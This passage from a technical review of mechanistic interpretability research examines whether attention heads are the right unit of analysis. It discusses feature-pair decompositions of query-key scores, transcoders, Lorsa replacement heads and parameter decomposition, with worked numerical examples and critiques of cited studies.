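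Two models with the same architecture could also divide work among their heads differently because one was trained on more text. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) reports on small BERT models, which learn to fill in masked words, trained on datasets of different sizes. In BERT, heads can specialise in syntactic relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. In the paper's theoretical model, this kind of specialisation appears abruptly once there is enough data. However, the theory concerns when heads specialise, and a head that hasn't specialised isn't necessarily in superposition with others.

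### When sharpening a head hurts the model

A small transformer trained on a recognition task provides more direct evidence that heads depend on one another. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention-only models with eight heads per layer. Each input contains two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character for the model to label. The characters come from 12,800 classes, and the third always shares a class with one of the first two.

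By the end of training, the model has memorised which label goes with which class. The second-layer heads attend from the last character to the correct label in the input and copy it. If the input doesn't contain the correct label, the model does little better than chance.

On average, all eight heads in the second layer seem to do the same thing. They put about 80% of their attention on the correct label and never come close to 100%. But on individual inputs, their attention can differ considerably.

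Singh and colleagues tested whether sharper attention would improve the heads' performance. They lowered the temperature of the softmax, which is the same as multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one. For a choice between two labels, doubling the scores turns weights of 0.8 and 0.2 into about 0.94 and 0.06. Sharpening a head improved performance when it was the only active head in the second layer, but sharpening one head when all eight were active often made the model worse.

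The researchers suspect that the heads store the 12,800 associations in superposition, but call the evidence preliminary. There is also a simpler explanation. Suppose two heads copy labels with equal strength. On some input, one head gives the correct label a weight of 0.3 and the other 0.8. The correct label gets 1.1 in total and the wrong one 0.9, so the model answers correctly. If we double the first head's scores, its weight on the correct label falls to about 0.16. The totals become 0.96 and 1.04, and the model answers incorrectly.

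In this example, both heads do the same job, but the weaker one's attention is less concentrated when it is wrong. Sharpening removes that information. The experiment is therefore good evidence against judging each head alone, but it doesn't distinguish attention superposition from a distributed function.

The number of associations doesn't settle this either. We could count them as 12,800 jobs or as one job with a long list of labels, just as the skip-trigrams turned out to need only two jobs. Here the list is arbitrary, so the model does have to store it somewhere, but it could use overlapping directions of its 64-dimensional residual stream instead of combinations of heads.

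The same study shows that a head's role can change even when the head changes little. Earlier in training, the two layers formed an induction circuit, which used the labels given in the input instead of memorised ones. Later, the first-layer heads stopped attending from each label to the character before it and attended to the label itself instead, and the model switched to its memorised associations. The second layer stayed largely the same during this switch.

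To measure this dependence at the end of training, Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, where chance is 50%. Removing its contribution to the values reduced accuracy to 59.3%, but removing its contribution to the queries reduced it only to 95.4%. The second-layer heads therefore depend on the first layer mainly through the keys and values at the labels, and much less through their queries. We can't tell from the second-layer heads' weights alone which of the two strategies they serve.

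### Evidence from language models

In large models, a routing job could be spread over heads in one layer or carried out by several alternative circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that a language model can have several small, structurally different circuits that each support the same task. The method searches repeatedly and penalises overlap with circuits it has already found. So even if the heads in one circuit have clear roles, that circuit may not be the only explanation of how the model does the task. But the circuits may be backups for one another, so finding several doesn't show that any one job needs a combination of heads.

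In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared learned features that could draw on several heads of a layer with features restricted to one head each. In an 18-layer transformer, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition. It is stronger evidence that functions are distributed across heads, because the researchers chose the number of features, 100,000, and many of the induction features used nearly the same combination of heads. If we count those as one routing job, the layer has far fewer jobs than features, and how many more jobs it has than heads remains unknown.

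## Can attention scores be explained by pairs of features?

A head that shares its functions with other heads still computes each attention score as a bilinear form, so researchers can look for smaller units inside it. One candidate is a pair of features, one in the query and one in the key, and a number for how much the pair adds to the score. Unlike singular vectors, these features need not be orthogonal, and a head can match more of them than it has dimensions. They usually come from a sparse autoencoder, so researchers don't have to choose them in advance the way Lee and colleagues did for their contrastive subspaces.

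### Expanding one score

An SAE writes each residual vector as a sum of feature directions $d$ multiplied by their activations, plus a constant bias $b$. Whatever it fails to reproduce is the error $\varepsilon$:

$$x_i = \sum_p a_p d_p + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_q c_q d_q + b + \varepsilon_j$$

Substituting both sums into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} a_p\, c_q\, \frac{d_p^\top W_{QK}\, d_q}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

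The fraction is a fixed number for each pair of features, and the prompt supplies only the activations. Changing the basis of the head's query-key space doesn't alter this number, which makes it more trustworthy than an angle between keys. (With rotary encoding, each pair has a different number for every distance.)

Take the prompt from the first section, in which some heads attend from the last "Mary" to "Sue". The numbers here are invented. Suppose the query's "Mary" feature has an activation of 2, the key's "token after 'Mary'" feature also has an activation of 2, and the fixed number for this pair is 1.5. The pair then contributes 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6. Filling in the other entries, and leaving out the bias, might give this table:

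| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle | Key: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 6.0 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Query: name of aunt or uncle | −0.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Query: error | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.4 |

The four feature pairs contribute 9.4 of the total score of 11.0, and the five entries that involve an error contribute the other 1.6. That 1.6 is small partly by luck, because some of the five entries cancel. Their absolute values add up to 3.4. Errors in the query and key also compound. If the features captured 90% of what the head reads in each, their pairs would contribute only 81% of the score.

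Suppose the text also mentions an Aunt Jane, and "Jane" has the same aunt-or-uncle feature as "Sue". Leaving out the errors, "Jane" scores 0.6 + 3.0 = 3.6 and "Sue" scores 9.4. The whole difference of 5.8 comes from the table's first column. The entry of 3.0 is the second largest for "Sue", but it doesn't help "Sue" get more attention than "Jane" because both scores include it. It would matter if the only competitor were an ordinary word. A list of pairs for a single score therefore can't show which pairs determined where the head attended.

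### First tests in small models

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) expanded scores in this way for a six-layer transformer trained to predict legal Othello moves. One head attends to the opponent's moves. In that head's score between two successive moves, the largest contributions came from position embeddings and features that marked one move as black's and the other as white's. This is a fairly easy case, since players normally alternate and position alone mostly reveals who made each move. He and colleagues warned that their method explains individual scores but not their relative strength.

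Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, applied the expansion to GPT-2 small. In a text containing "WebM" and later "Web", an induction head attended from the second "Web" to the earlier "M". The top feature pairs matched a "Web" feature in the query with a "preceded by 'Web'" feature in the key. The induction circuit in attention-only models predicts this match, which here appears in a model that also has MLP layers.

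Ge and colleagues also compared the two possible orders of the names in the indirect-object task. The same heads performed the task in both orders, but with different features. When "Mary" came second, the name movers attended to her name through a feature for something that follows "and". When "Mary" came first, the key contained a feature for the main topic of the passage. They call this interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on one example of each order, but it shows how a label such as "name mover" can cover attention based on two different features.

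Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used features they defined themselves. To get a feature for "the indirect object is Mary", they averaged a component's activations over all prompts where this was true and subtracted the overall average. With these features, many interactions in the attention scores were close to zero, and the few large ones were those that the known circuit predicts. They chose the features to fit that circuit, so the result supports the existing account of the task but doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder would discover it.

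### Which head's score should be expanded?

A model computes many attention scores on every prompt, and most are irrelevant to the answer. Kamath and colleagues use an attribution graph to choose among them. Its nodes are the features active on a prompt, and its edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another. Anthropic's earlier graphs held the attention patterns fixed and added up the effects of all the heads. For a prompt ending in "Aunt", where the answer was "Sally", such a graph showed only that the earlier "Sally" token made that answer more likely. It didn't show which heads carried the information or why they attended to that token.

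Assigning an edge to particular heads is hard if its two features are many layers apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a contribution that crosses ten layers can bypass each layer's attention or pass through any of its heads. That gives $13^{10}$, or about 138 billion, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only adjacent layers. An edge can then still pass through several heads in parallel, but not in sequence.

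The contribution of head $h$ to an edge, which they call its head loading, is then

$$a_s\, a_t\; \big(v_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, v_s\big)\; A^h_{ts}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. The researchers find the heads with the highest loadings and expand their scores into feature pairs, a step they call QK attribution.

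The drawback is that steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, so an explanation of such a step may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they tried accumulated larger errors across layers, until error nodes dominated the graph.

### Worked cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that attend from the last "Aunt" to "Sally" give higher scores to tokens with a feature for names in general and to tokens with a feature for names of aunts and uncles. "Sally" has the second feature because other heads have already moved information to it from the first "Aunt". These other heads look like previous-token heads, but their scores come mainly from a match between a "first name" feature in the query and a "title preceding a name" feature in the key. Kamath and colleagues did not analyze how position affects these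 scores, although it should matter if a text contains several titles and names.

The researchers tested the account by turning down the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads compute their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate when the first ones stop attending. A feature pair may therefore explain a head's score without showing that the model needs that head.

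The next case was a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). Earlier graphs showed features for "small" leading to features for "large", but not what made the model reverse the meaning. QK attribution pointed to features for "opposite" in the query and for adjectives in the key. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model's output shifted from "grand" towards "petit" and its synonyms. Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect.

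For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads matched a "correct answer" feature on the right option. Part of the match came from the query's bias term, so these heads favour correct answers whatever the query contains. Features showing that the model had to choose an option strengthened this preference. Kamath and colleagues report that they confirmed the mechanism by suppressing the feature on the correct option and adding it to a wrong one. The feature pairs explain how the heads select the option marked as correct, but the researchers couldn't explain how earlier layers had worked out which answer was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

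In the heads that check whether a banana is yellow, "yellow" in the query interacts directly with "banana" in the key. This interaction raises the scores of one group of heads and lowers those of another, and "red" in the query has the opposite effect on each group. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

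The same heads also seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", the query at "23" contained a feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5, which matched the "5" in the key. When the sum contained a 6 instead, the signs again reversed. The eigenvalues of the QK matrices skewed positive for the heads that respond to a fit and negative for those that respond to a clash. The eigenvalues don't depend on any SAE, so they provide independent support. Two kinds of question are too few to establish that checking for fit is the general role of these heads, and Kamath and colleagues call the conclusion preliminary.

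The interventions in these cases test individual features rather than pairs. Turning down the aunt-or-uncle feature in a key changes every pair that includes it, which is a whole column of the table, and turning down "yellow" in a query changes a whole row. To test one pair, researchers would have to change only that pair's entry.

### Learning which pairs matter

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size. An SAE for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features gives each head about 604 million pairs. Only active features contribute to a score on a given prompt, but even in the small Othello model, He and colleagues found about 1,000 active features at each position, so one score would be a sum of about a million terms.

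Many small terms can add up to a large share of an attention score. Suppose 50 features are active on the query side and 50 on the key side, which gives 2,500 pairs. If the ten largest pairs contribute 1 each and the other 2,490 contribute 0.004 on average, a list of the top ten could look convincing but would leave out about half the score.

The fixed numbers in the table can also be misleading. A pair may have a large number even though its features are only ever weakly active. The features in some pairs may never occur together, and the model could even place their directions close together because the overlap would do no harm.

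Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to learn both the features and the important pairs from attention itself. Their method has two steps:

1. Train two sparse dictionaries that read the residual stream. One produces queries and the other produces keys, for all the heads in a layer. The main training target is the layer's attention patterns, so the dictionaries can ignore differences among low scores that the softmax reduces to almost nothing.
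2. Build the table of feature pairs for every head, multiply each entry by a mask, and train the mask to remove as many entries as possible while preserving the patterns.

In the first step they also combined the new queries with the original keys, and the new keys with the original queries. Without this, the two dictionaries could have learned a different basis from the model's.

They applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary. The full table for a layer has 2,400 × 2,400 × 12, or about 69 million, entries. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. Only 14 to 20 features were active at a time in each dictionary. Putting the reconstructed patterns into the model recovered almost all the performance lost by removing the originals, though removing them from one layer did relatively little harm.

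The figure of 99.9% makes the table look sparser than it is, because 80% to 95% of the features had died, meaning that they were never active:

| Features still in use | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the query dictionary | 144 | 157 | 270 |
| In the key dictionary | 524 | 256 | 466 |

The mask removed 80% to 90% of the entries among live features, leaving an average of about 2,100 to 4,250 per head. That is still far too many for a person to summarise as a single role, and many of the features were hard to interpret. Wynroe and Sharkey see the small number of live features as possible evidence that attention uses only a fraction of what the residual stream contains, but they think their dictionaries were poorly trained.

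In the indirect-object task, heads 10.0 and 10.7 had the same strongest feature pair: a query feature active on prepositions and conjunctions, and a key feature active on names. Head 10.0 copies names and head 10.7 suppresses copying, so two heads can attend based on the same features but have opposite effects. The pair also does not explain which of several names a head attends to.

A second query feature, active on titles before names, matched the same key feature. The heads responded to the two query features with different strengths. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that this could explain why the model has so many apparently redundant name movers, since each may handle some contexts more than others.

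### Giving each feature a single partner

Another way to avoid a huge table is to allow each query feature to interact with only one key feature. Jermyn and colleagues call this QK diagonalization, because it leaves only the diagonal of the table. If $g_k$ and $h_k$ are the activations of the $k$-th query and key features, the reconstructed score is

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_k g_k(x_i)\, h_k(x_j)$$

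The number of pairs now grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. Training compares the softmax of these scores with the head's real attention pattern and penalises activating many features at once.

Singular value decomposition already gives this sum exactly, with one term per head dimension. A learned version is simpler only if it needs far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues found no setup that met this condition and also reduced the normalised error to about 0.25, a lenient target that would still leave about a quarter of the variation in the patterns unexplained.

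In almost every version the researchers tried, roughly 1,000 features for induction accounted for nearly all of the dictionary's performance, however many features it had. When they trained on one head, the other features were usually dead. When they trained on all of a layer's heads together, the other features often stayed active but cancelled one another. Adding features usually lowers an ordinary autoencoder's error, but it didn't help here.

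The induction features were often easy to interpret, and they matched more than exact repeats. Some matched surnames, some matched syllables starting with C or K, and others matched words for directions. This fits the fuzzy induction that HeadVis later found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the form of the features caused the failure. Each pair has rank one, so it compares one number from the query with one number from the key. Comparing identities across a ten-dimensional subspace takes at least ten such pairs, even if the head is applying one simple rule. Ten dimensions is realistic, since the lexical subspaces that Lee and colleagues found had a rank of 9 or 10. Jermyn and colleagues were therefore turning to features of higher rank. They present the work as preliminary, and poor training could also explain the failure.

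Wynroe and Sharkey's better reconstructions don't contradict this result, because they used a different model and a different measure of error, and let each query feature interact with many key features.

### From pairs to rules

A table of feature pairs explains only where a head attends. Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from GPT-2 small that also explain how this attention affects the head's output. For each feature of the output, they calculate how strongly a pair of input features raises the attention score and how strongly attending to the key feature activates the output feature.

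The earlier web-address example shows why both numbers are necessary. The query feature for "com" has a fixed score of 0.079 with "://" and 0.097 with "twitter". Attending to "://" activates the output feature with a strength of 0.119, compared with −0.007 for "twitter". Ranking the pairs by attention alone would put "twitter", the distractor, first.

Friedman and colleagues cut the 604 million possible pairs to 10,000 for each output feature. They took the 100 key features that most activate the output feature, then the 100 query features that attend most strongly to each of those. Ranking these pairs by their measured effect on a small set of texts identified more of the cases where the output feature was active, with fewer rules, than ranking by the weights alone, but it also produced more false positives.

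About 100 rules were enough to describe most output features well (see the section on small transformers). But the model has 144 heads, each with a dictionary of 2,048 output features, so describing all of its attention at 100 rules per feature could take about 29 million rules. Although each rule is readable on its own, someone would still have to find the patterns among them.

Friedman and colleagues' way of selecting candidates can also miss important pairs. A head might attend to the previous token because of its position, then copy information about its meaning. The feature that attracts attention then has little effect on the output, so the search may leave it out. They acknowledge this limitation. They also note that a rule may depend on the balance between several pairs, such as one that raises the score for matching content and another that lowers it for distance.

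Some of the head's behaviour comes from the softmax rather than from any pair of features. One output feature in the first layer tends to be more active the more often "games" appears in the text. Suppose each occurrence of "games" has the same score as a default position, and other tokens get no attention. The total attention weight on "games" is then 1/2 with one occurrence, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. The score for each occurrence stays the same, so a table of feature pairs would look the same regardless of the number of occurrences.

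### Are SAE features the right vocabulary?

An ordinary SAE is trained to reproduce activations, so it tends to learn features that account for a lot of their variation. A head may depend on a feature that accounts for much less. Makelov and colleagues found an example in head 10.0, whose queries contain the names of both the indirect object and the subject. Removing either name changed the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount. But SAEs trained on these queries consistently learned features for individual indirect objects and few for individual subjects.

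The indirect-object features were only slightly larger than the subject features. When the researchers shrank them and retrained the SAEs, more subject features appeared. In a table of pairs built from the original dictionary, the subject's effect would appear in the error or be spread over other features, even though the head clearly uses the subject. The researchers trained these SAEs only on indirect-object prompts, but they reproduced the problem in a toy model.

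Friedman and colleagues propose learning the input features together with the attention features, favouring short rules. Training on attention patterns, as in the bilinear dictionaries and QK diagonalization, also steers the features towards what a head uses. But features learned for one layer's attention need not correspond to those that explain the rest of the model. Kamath and colleagues can trace a residual-stream feature back through the graph to see how it arose. With a dictionary made only for attention, researchers would first have to work out how its features connect to those in the rest of the model.

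## Do learned units that cross head boundaries work better than heads?

Feature pairs explain the score of one head at a time. When several heads share a routing job, researchers have to collect the pairs from each head and work out what they have in common. Other methods learn units that can span several heads from the start. Some reuse the attention patterns of the existing heads, some train many new heads to imitate a whole attention layer, and some split the layer's weights into pieces without regard to head boundaries.

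### Mixing the patterns of existing heads

Jermyn and colleagues borrow patterns with multitoken transcoders (MTCs). An MTC reads the residual stream before a layer, at every position in the text, and learns to predict what the attention layer adds to it. (In some versions it predicts the stream after the whole layer, including the MLP.) Each feature has an encoder $e_f$ that reads the source position and a direction that it writes at the destination. It also has a number $\ell_f^h$ for each head, which sets how much of that head's pattern it uses. Its activation at position $i$ is

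$$a_f(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h \ell_f^h A^h_{ij} \Big)\, e_f(x_j)$$

The sum in brackets is the feature's own attention pattern. Effective subspace attention combines heads in the same way, but it takes the weights from the heads' OV matrices instead of learning them as an MTC does. The MTC also includes a pattern in which every position attends only to itself, so a feature can act on a token without moving information.

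The learned numbers can be negative, and a common type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. With weights of 1 and −1, its activation would be $e_f(x_i) - e_f(x_{i-1})$, which is zero unless $e_f$ changes from one token to the next. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that such features work like edge detectors, though they aren't sure what the model uses them for. Other features were easier to understand, including one that attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s.

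Many features were spread across the heads in nearly the same proportions as one another. Besides the induction features, groups like this included ones for delimiters, for induction in computer code, and for the token's place in a sentence or clause. Features in such a group share an attention pattern and differ only in what information they move, so the group is closer to a routing unit than any single feature is.

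The group sizes followed a smooth power law, however many groups the researchers set the clustering method to find. They had thought the groups might come in two sizes, small ones for skip-trigrams and large ones for copying. A layer's routing jobs are therefore hard to count, because there is no obvious scale at which one ends and another begins.

### What does the one-head limit cost?

In the main comparison with heads, described earlier, restricting each feature to one head meant that two to four times as many features had to be active to reach the same error. We should expect the unrestricted version to do at least as well, because its features can still use just one head each, so the size of the gap is more informative. If a job were spread evenly over three heads, the restricted version would need about three features to reproduce it, so a factor of two to four is roughly what we would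 expect if most active features in the unrestricted version drew on two to four heads. But restricting each feature to one head may also make training harder, which would widen the gap too.

Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether it helps to learn what a feature moves and where it moves it at the same time. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE to choose the features and a separate decoder to move each one through a single head. This two-step method did somewhat better than the single-head MTC when few features were active and the error was high. Elsewhere it was about as good or substantially worse, and its features were harder to interpret. The features that best describe a token may therefore be a poor guide to what attention moves. The same problem arises when researchers expand attention scores in SAE features.

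### Do the units span layers too?

To look for units that cross layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the value vectors of all the heads in layer 4 and in layer 10, and a joint SAE on both layers. They chose layers 4 and 10 because those had the clearest induction heads. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention representations span layers.

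The factor of two could also come from repeated input. The residual stream can carry a feature from layer 4 to layer 10, and the heads in both layers may read it. If the token is "cat", for example, both sets of values may contain a "cat" feature. Two separate SAEs need one active feature each to describe it, while a joint SAE needs only one, even if the two layers send the information to different places for different purposes. Value vectors contain no attention patterns, so this experiment can't show that two layers share a routing function.

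The way the researchers combined the errors of the separate SAEs may also favour the joint one. They added the two normalised errors and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If each error is a share of variance and the layers have equal variance, the combined error should be the average, so dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2 makes it about 41% too high.

An MTC can describe routing that several heads share. But Jermyn and colleagues acknowledge that neither MTCs nor value SAEs explain why the model attends where it does. In a multiple-choice question, for example, an MTC feature might bring information from the correct option to the end of the prompt, but it uses an attention pattern that the model's heads have already computed to select that option.

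### Training a layer of new heads

A replacement that computes its own patterns could in principle explain that choice. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried an attention replacement layer, a layer with many more heads than the original, which they trained to produce the same output from the same input. They wanted each new head to do one simple job, so they penalised it by

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

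where $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

An example shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. Suppose the original layer implements ten independent skip-trigrams, each of which needs one singular value of 1 in each matrix. Ten separate heads would each have a penalty of 1, for a total of 10. If one head held all ten skip-trigrams, the singular values in each matrix would sum to 10, and with $\beta = 0.75$ the penalty would be $100^{0.75}$, or about 32. The penalty is therefore lower for separate heads, as it is for any $\beta$ above ½.

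The penalty favors keeping an induction rule in one head whenever $\beta$ is below 1. If the rule matches ten dimensions and copies five, one head has a penalty of $50^{0.75}$, or about 19, at $\beta = 0.75$. Leaving aside the softmax, splitting the rule into one-dimensional heads would take 50 of them, because a match in any of the ten dimensions must be able to trigger copying in all five. Those heads would have a total penalty of 50.

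Some of the new heads implemented particular skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always messy. The researchers blame the training, which had many adjustable parts and no clear measure for comparing versions. They think the approach could probably work, though not easily.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025) got further with a similar idea, Lorsa, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They limited each new head to one output dimension instead of penalising complex heads. Each head reads one number $v_j = w_v \cdot x_j$ from each position, averages these numbers using its own attention pattern, and writes the result $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ along one direction. At each token, only the heads with the largest $z$ contribute to the output.

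| Per attention layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original → Lorsa | 2.25M → 18M | 64M → 512M |

He and colleagues also wanted one-dimensional queries and keys, but performance dropped sharply when the query-key dimension fell below that of the original heads. They therefore kept the full dimension and, to limit the number of parameters, had groups of 64 Lorsa heads (128 in Llama) share query and key weights. The drop in performance is consistent with the failure of QK diagonalization, which also tried to explain attention patterns with one-dimensional matches.

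Each group is almost an ordinary attention head whose output dimensions can switch on and off separately. If we count attention patterns, the Pythia replacement has 96 routing units per layer rather than 6,000. Heads in the same group often have related functions, but He and colleagues saw no clear connection in some groups, which makes those groups polysemantic in the same way as an ordinary head.

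The new attention patterns also improved the fit only slightly. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the attention layer's output unexplained with freely trained query and key weights, and 12.4% with those weights fixed to the original model's. He et al. take the difference as evidence that Lorsa learns something the original query and key weights don't contain. But the difference is small, so most of Lorsa's accuracy doesn't depend on learning better attention patterns.

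### What the new heads do

To measure interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a Lorsa head from examples and then use the description to predict the head's behaviour on other text. They tested both the tokens where a head was most active and the earlier tokens that contributed most to its activation, in each of Pythia's 12 layers. Compared with SAE features trained on the attention output, Lorsa heads scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 24. On this test, Lorsa heads are about as easy to describe as SAE features, but the test doesn't measure whether anyone can explain the match between query and key.

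The researchers found Lorsa versions of several known kinds of head, including induction, name mover and copy suppression heads. They also found successor heads, which continue sequences such as numbers, and heads that attend to the first token.

A new family of heads in Llama handles arithmetic. For "36+62=", three heads fetch information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. For the second number, one head responds to numbers from 38 to 63, another to numbers from 55 to 99, and a third to numbers ending in 2, which leaves only 62. No single head identifies either number, so even these small units have to be interpreted together. Their conditions also change with the operation. The head that responds to a second number ending in 2 in addition responds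 to 2 or 12 in multiplication.

Lorsa can also split one routing rule across too many heads. One of its heads in Pythia performs induction only when the next token is "you", and others do so for "ve", for last names or for abbreviations. Each head can write in only one direction, so a general copying rule requires many heads. Three heads in the same layer have the same description, "Abbreviations in parentheses". These heads satisfy the single-condition test more easily than an ordinary induction head, but a list of them doesn't show the rule they share.

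The "you" head draws almost equally on two of Pythia's original heads, both of which perform induction. He and colleagues counted the fewest original heads needed to account for 90% of each Lorsa head's output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed one, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more. By this count, about half of the Lorsa heads span several original heads, although the paper's main text gives the share as about 25%. That lower figure would match either the share that spans exactly two heads or the share that spans three or more. Many learned units therefore stay within one head even though nothing in the training requires them to.

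Most Lorsa heads were inactive, so the method found fewer functions than the total number of heads. He et al. also tried and failed to find Lorsa heads that interact across layers through their queries or keys, as previous-token and induction heads do, though they describe these attempts as early. Still, the induction circuit is the best-understood case of such interaction, so a good replacement for heads ought to recover it.

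### Splitting the weights instead

An MTC or a Lorsa layer is a new module trained to reproduce the output of an original one. It can have more capacity than the original (Lorsa has eight times as many parameters), so it could compute the same output in a different way. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the model's existing weights.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, dated April 2026, researchers led by the interpretability company Goodfire applied this method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The model has four layers, each with six 128-dimensional heads. They wrote every weight matrix outside the embeddings as a sum of parameter subcomponents plus a remainder:

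$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions. Many sets of subcomponents would add up to the same matrix, so training optimizes for a set in which the model needs only a few of them at any position.

A second network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each position, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

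$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength between 0 and 1, depending on $r_c$. The earlier method of Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, drew these numbers at random. The new one also searches for the values that do the most damage, which is why its name is adversarial parameter decomposition. A further penalty on subcomponents that are important very often encourages the method to separate unrelated jobs.

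The model must tolerate every combination of these ablations, because two subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose three subcomponents contribute 10, 5 and −5 to some output. Removing the last two together leaves the output at 10, so a test that removed them only as a pair would count both as unimportant. Removing only the 5 lowers the output to 5, and removing only the −5 raises it to 15, so a test of every combination counts both as important.

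Based on its reported dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also reads later tokens, which makes sense because a key may matter only if a later query matches it. So although a subcomponent's weights are simple to describe, the rule for when it matters can be complicated.

The finished decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents across the whole model, with an average of 205 active at each position.

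### Query-key pairs that span heads

Writing $r_c$ and $t_{c'}$ for the directions that query and key subcomponents read, and $u_c^h$ and $w_{c'}^h$ for what they write in head $h$, we can expand the head's score (leaving out its usual scaling) as

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (r_c \cdot x_i)\;\big(u_c^{h\top} R(j-i)\, w_{c'}^h\big)\;(t_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $R(j-i)$ is the rotation for the distance between the two positions. Every head uses the same two readings, $r_c \cdot x_i$ and $t_{c'} \cdot x_j$. Only the number in the middle varies from head to head and with distance. This is how a single pair can route information in several heads at once, and since the number doesn't depend on the basis of any head's query-key space, neither does the expansion.

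In layer 1, the second of four layers and the one the researchers studied most closely, only 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents were active. That gives 720 pairs for all six heads, far fewer than the tens of thousands of feature pairs per layer that bilinear dictionaries kept in GPT-2 small. If the rest of the query matrix is unimportant, the queries of all six heads depend on only 15 directions. This seems to conflict with Lorsa's need for at least 64 query-key dimensions, but the models differ, and layer 1 had the fewest active subcomponents of any layer.

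Most query and key subcomponents had weights in every head. The researchers call this weak evidence that the heads share computations, because each subcomponent is a piece of all the heads' stacked weights and so spans the heads by default. The size of its weights in each head also depends on the arbitrary basis of that head's query-key space.

The case studies are stronger evidence. Query subcomponent q:316 and key subcomponent k:329 interact strongly at short distances in several heads. One of these, head 1, is the layer's clearest previous-token head and puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Ablating q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to the average pattern. Subtracting just the q:316–k:329 term from the attention scores also removed attention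 to recent tokens.

It is less clear that this pair does a single routing job. The two subcomponents are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. If their readings also vary little, their product is nearly constant, and the pair mainly gives each head a preference for certain distances. Several heads with different preferences could share these two subcomponents just because they all need a constant signal.

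The heads also seem to copy different information from recent tokens. The subspaces their OV circuits read from overlapped about as much as random subspaces would, or slightly less. The researchers suggest that spreading this behaviour over several heads lets the model copy more information than a single head could, but they describe the effect as very weak.

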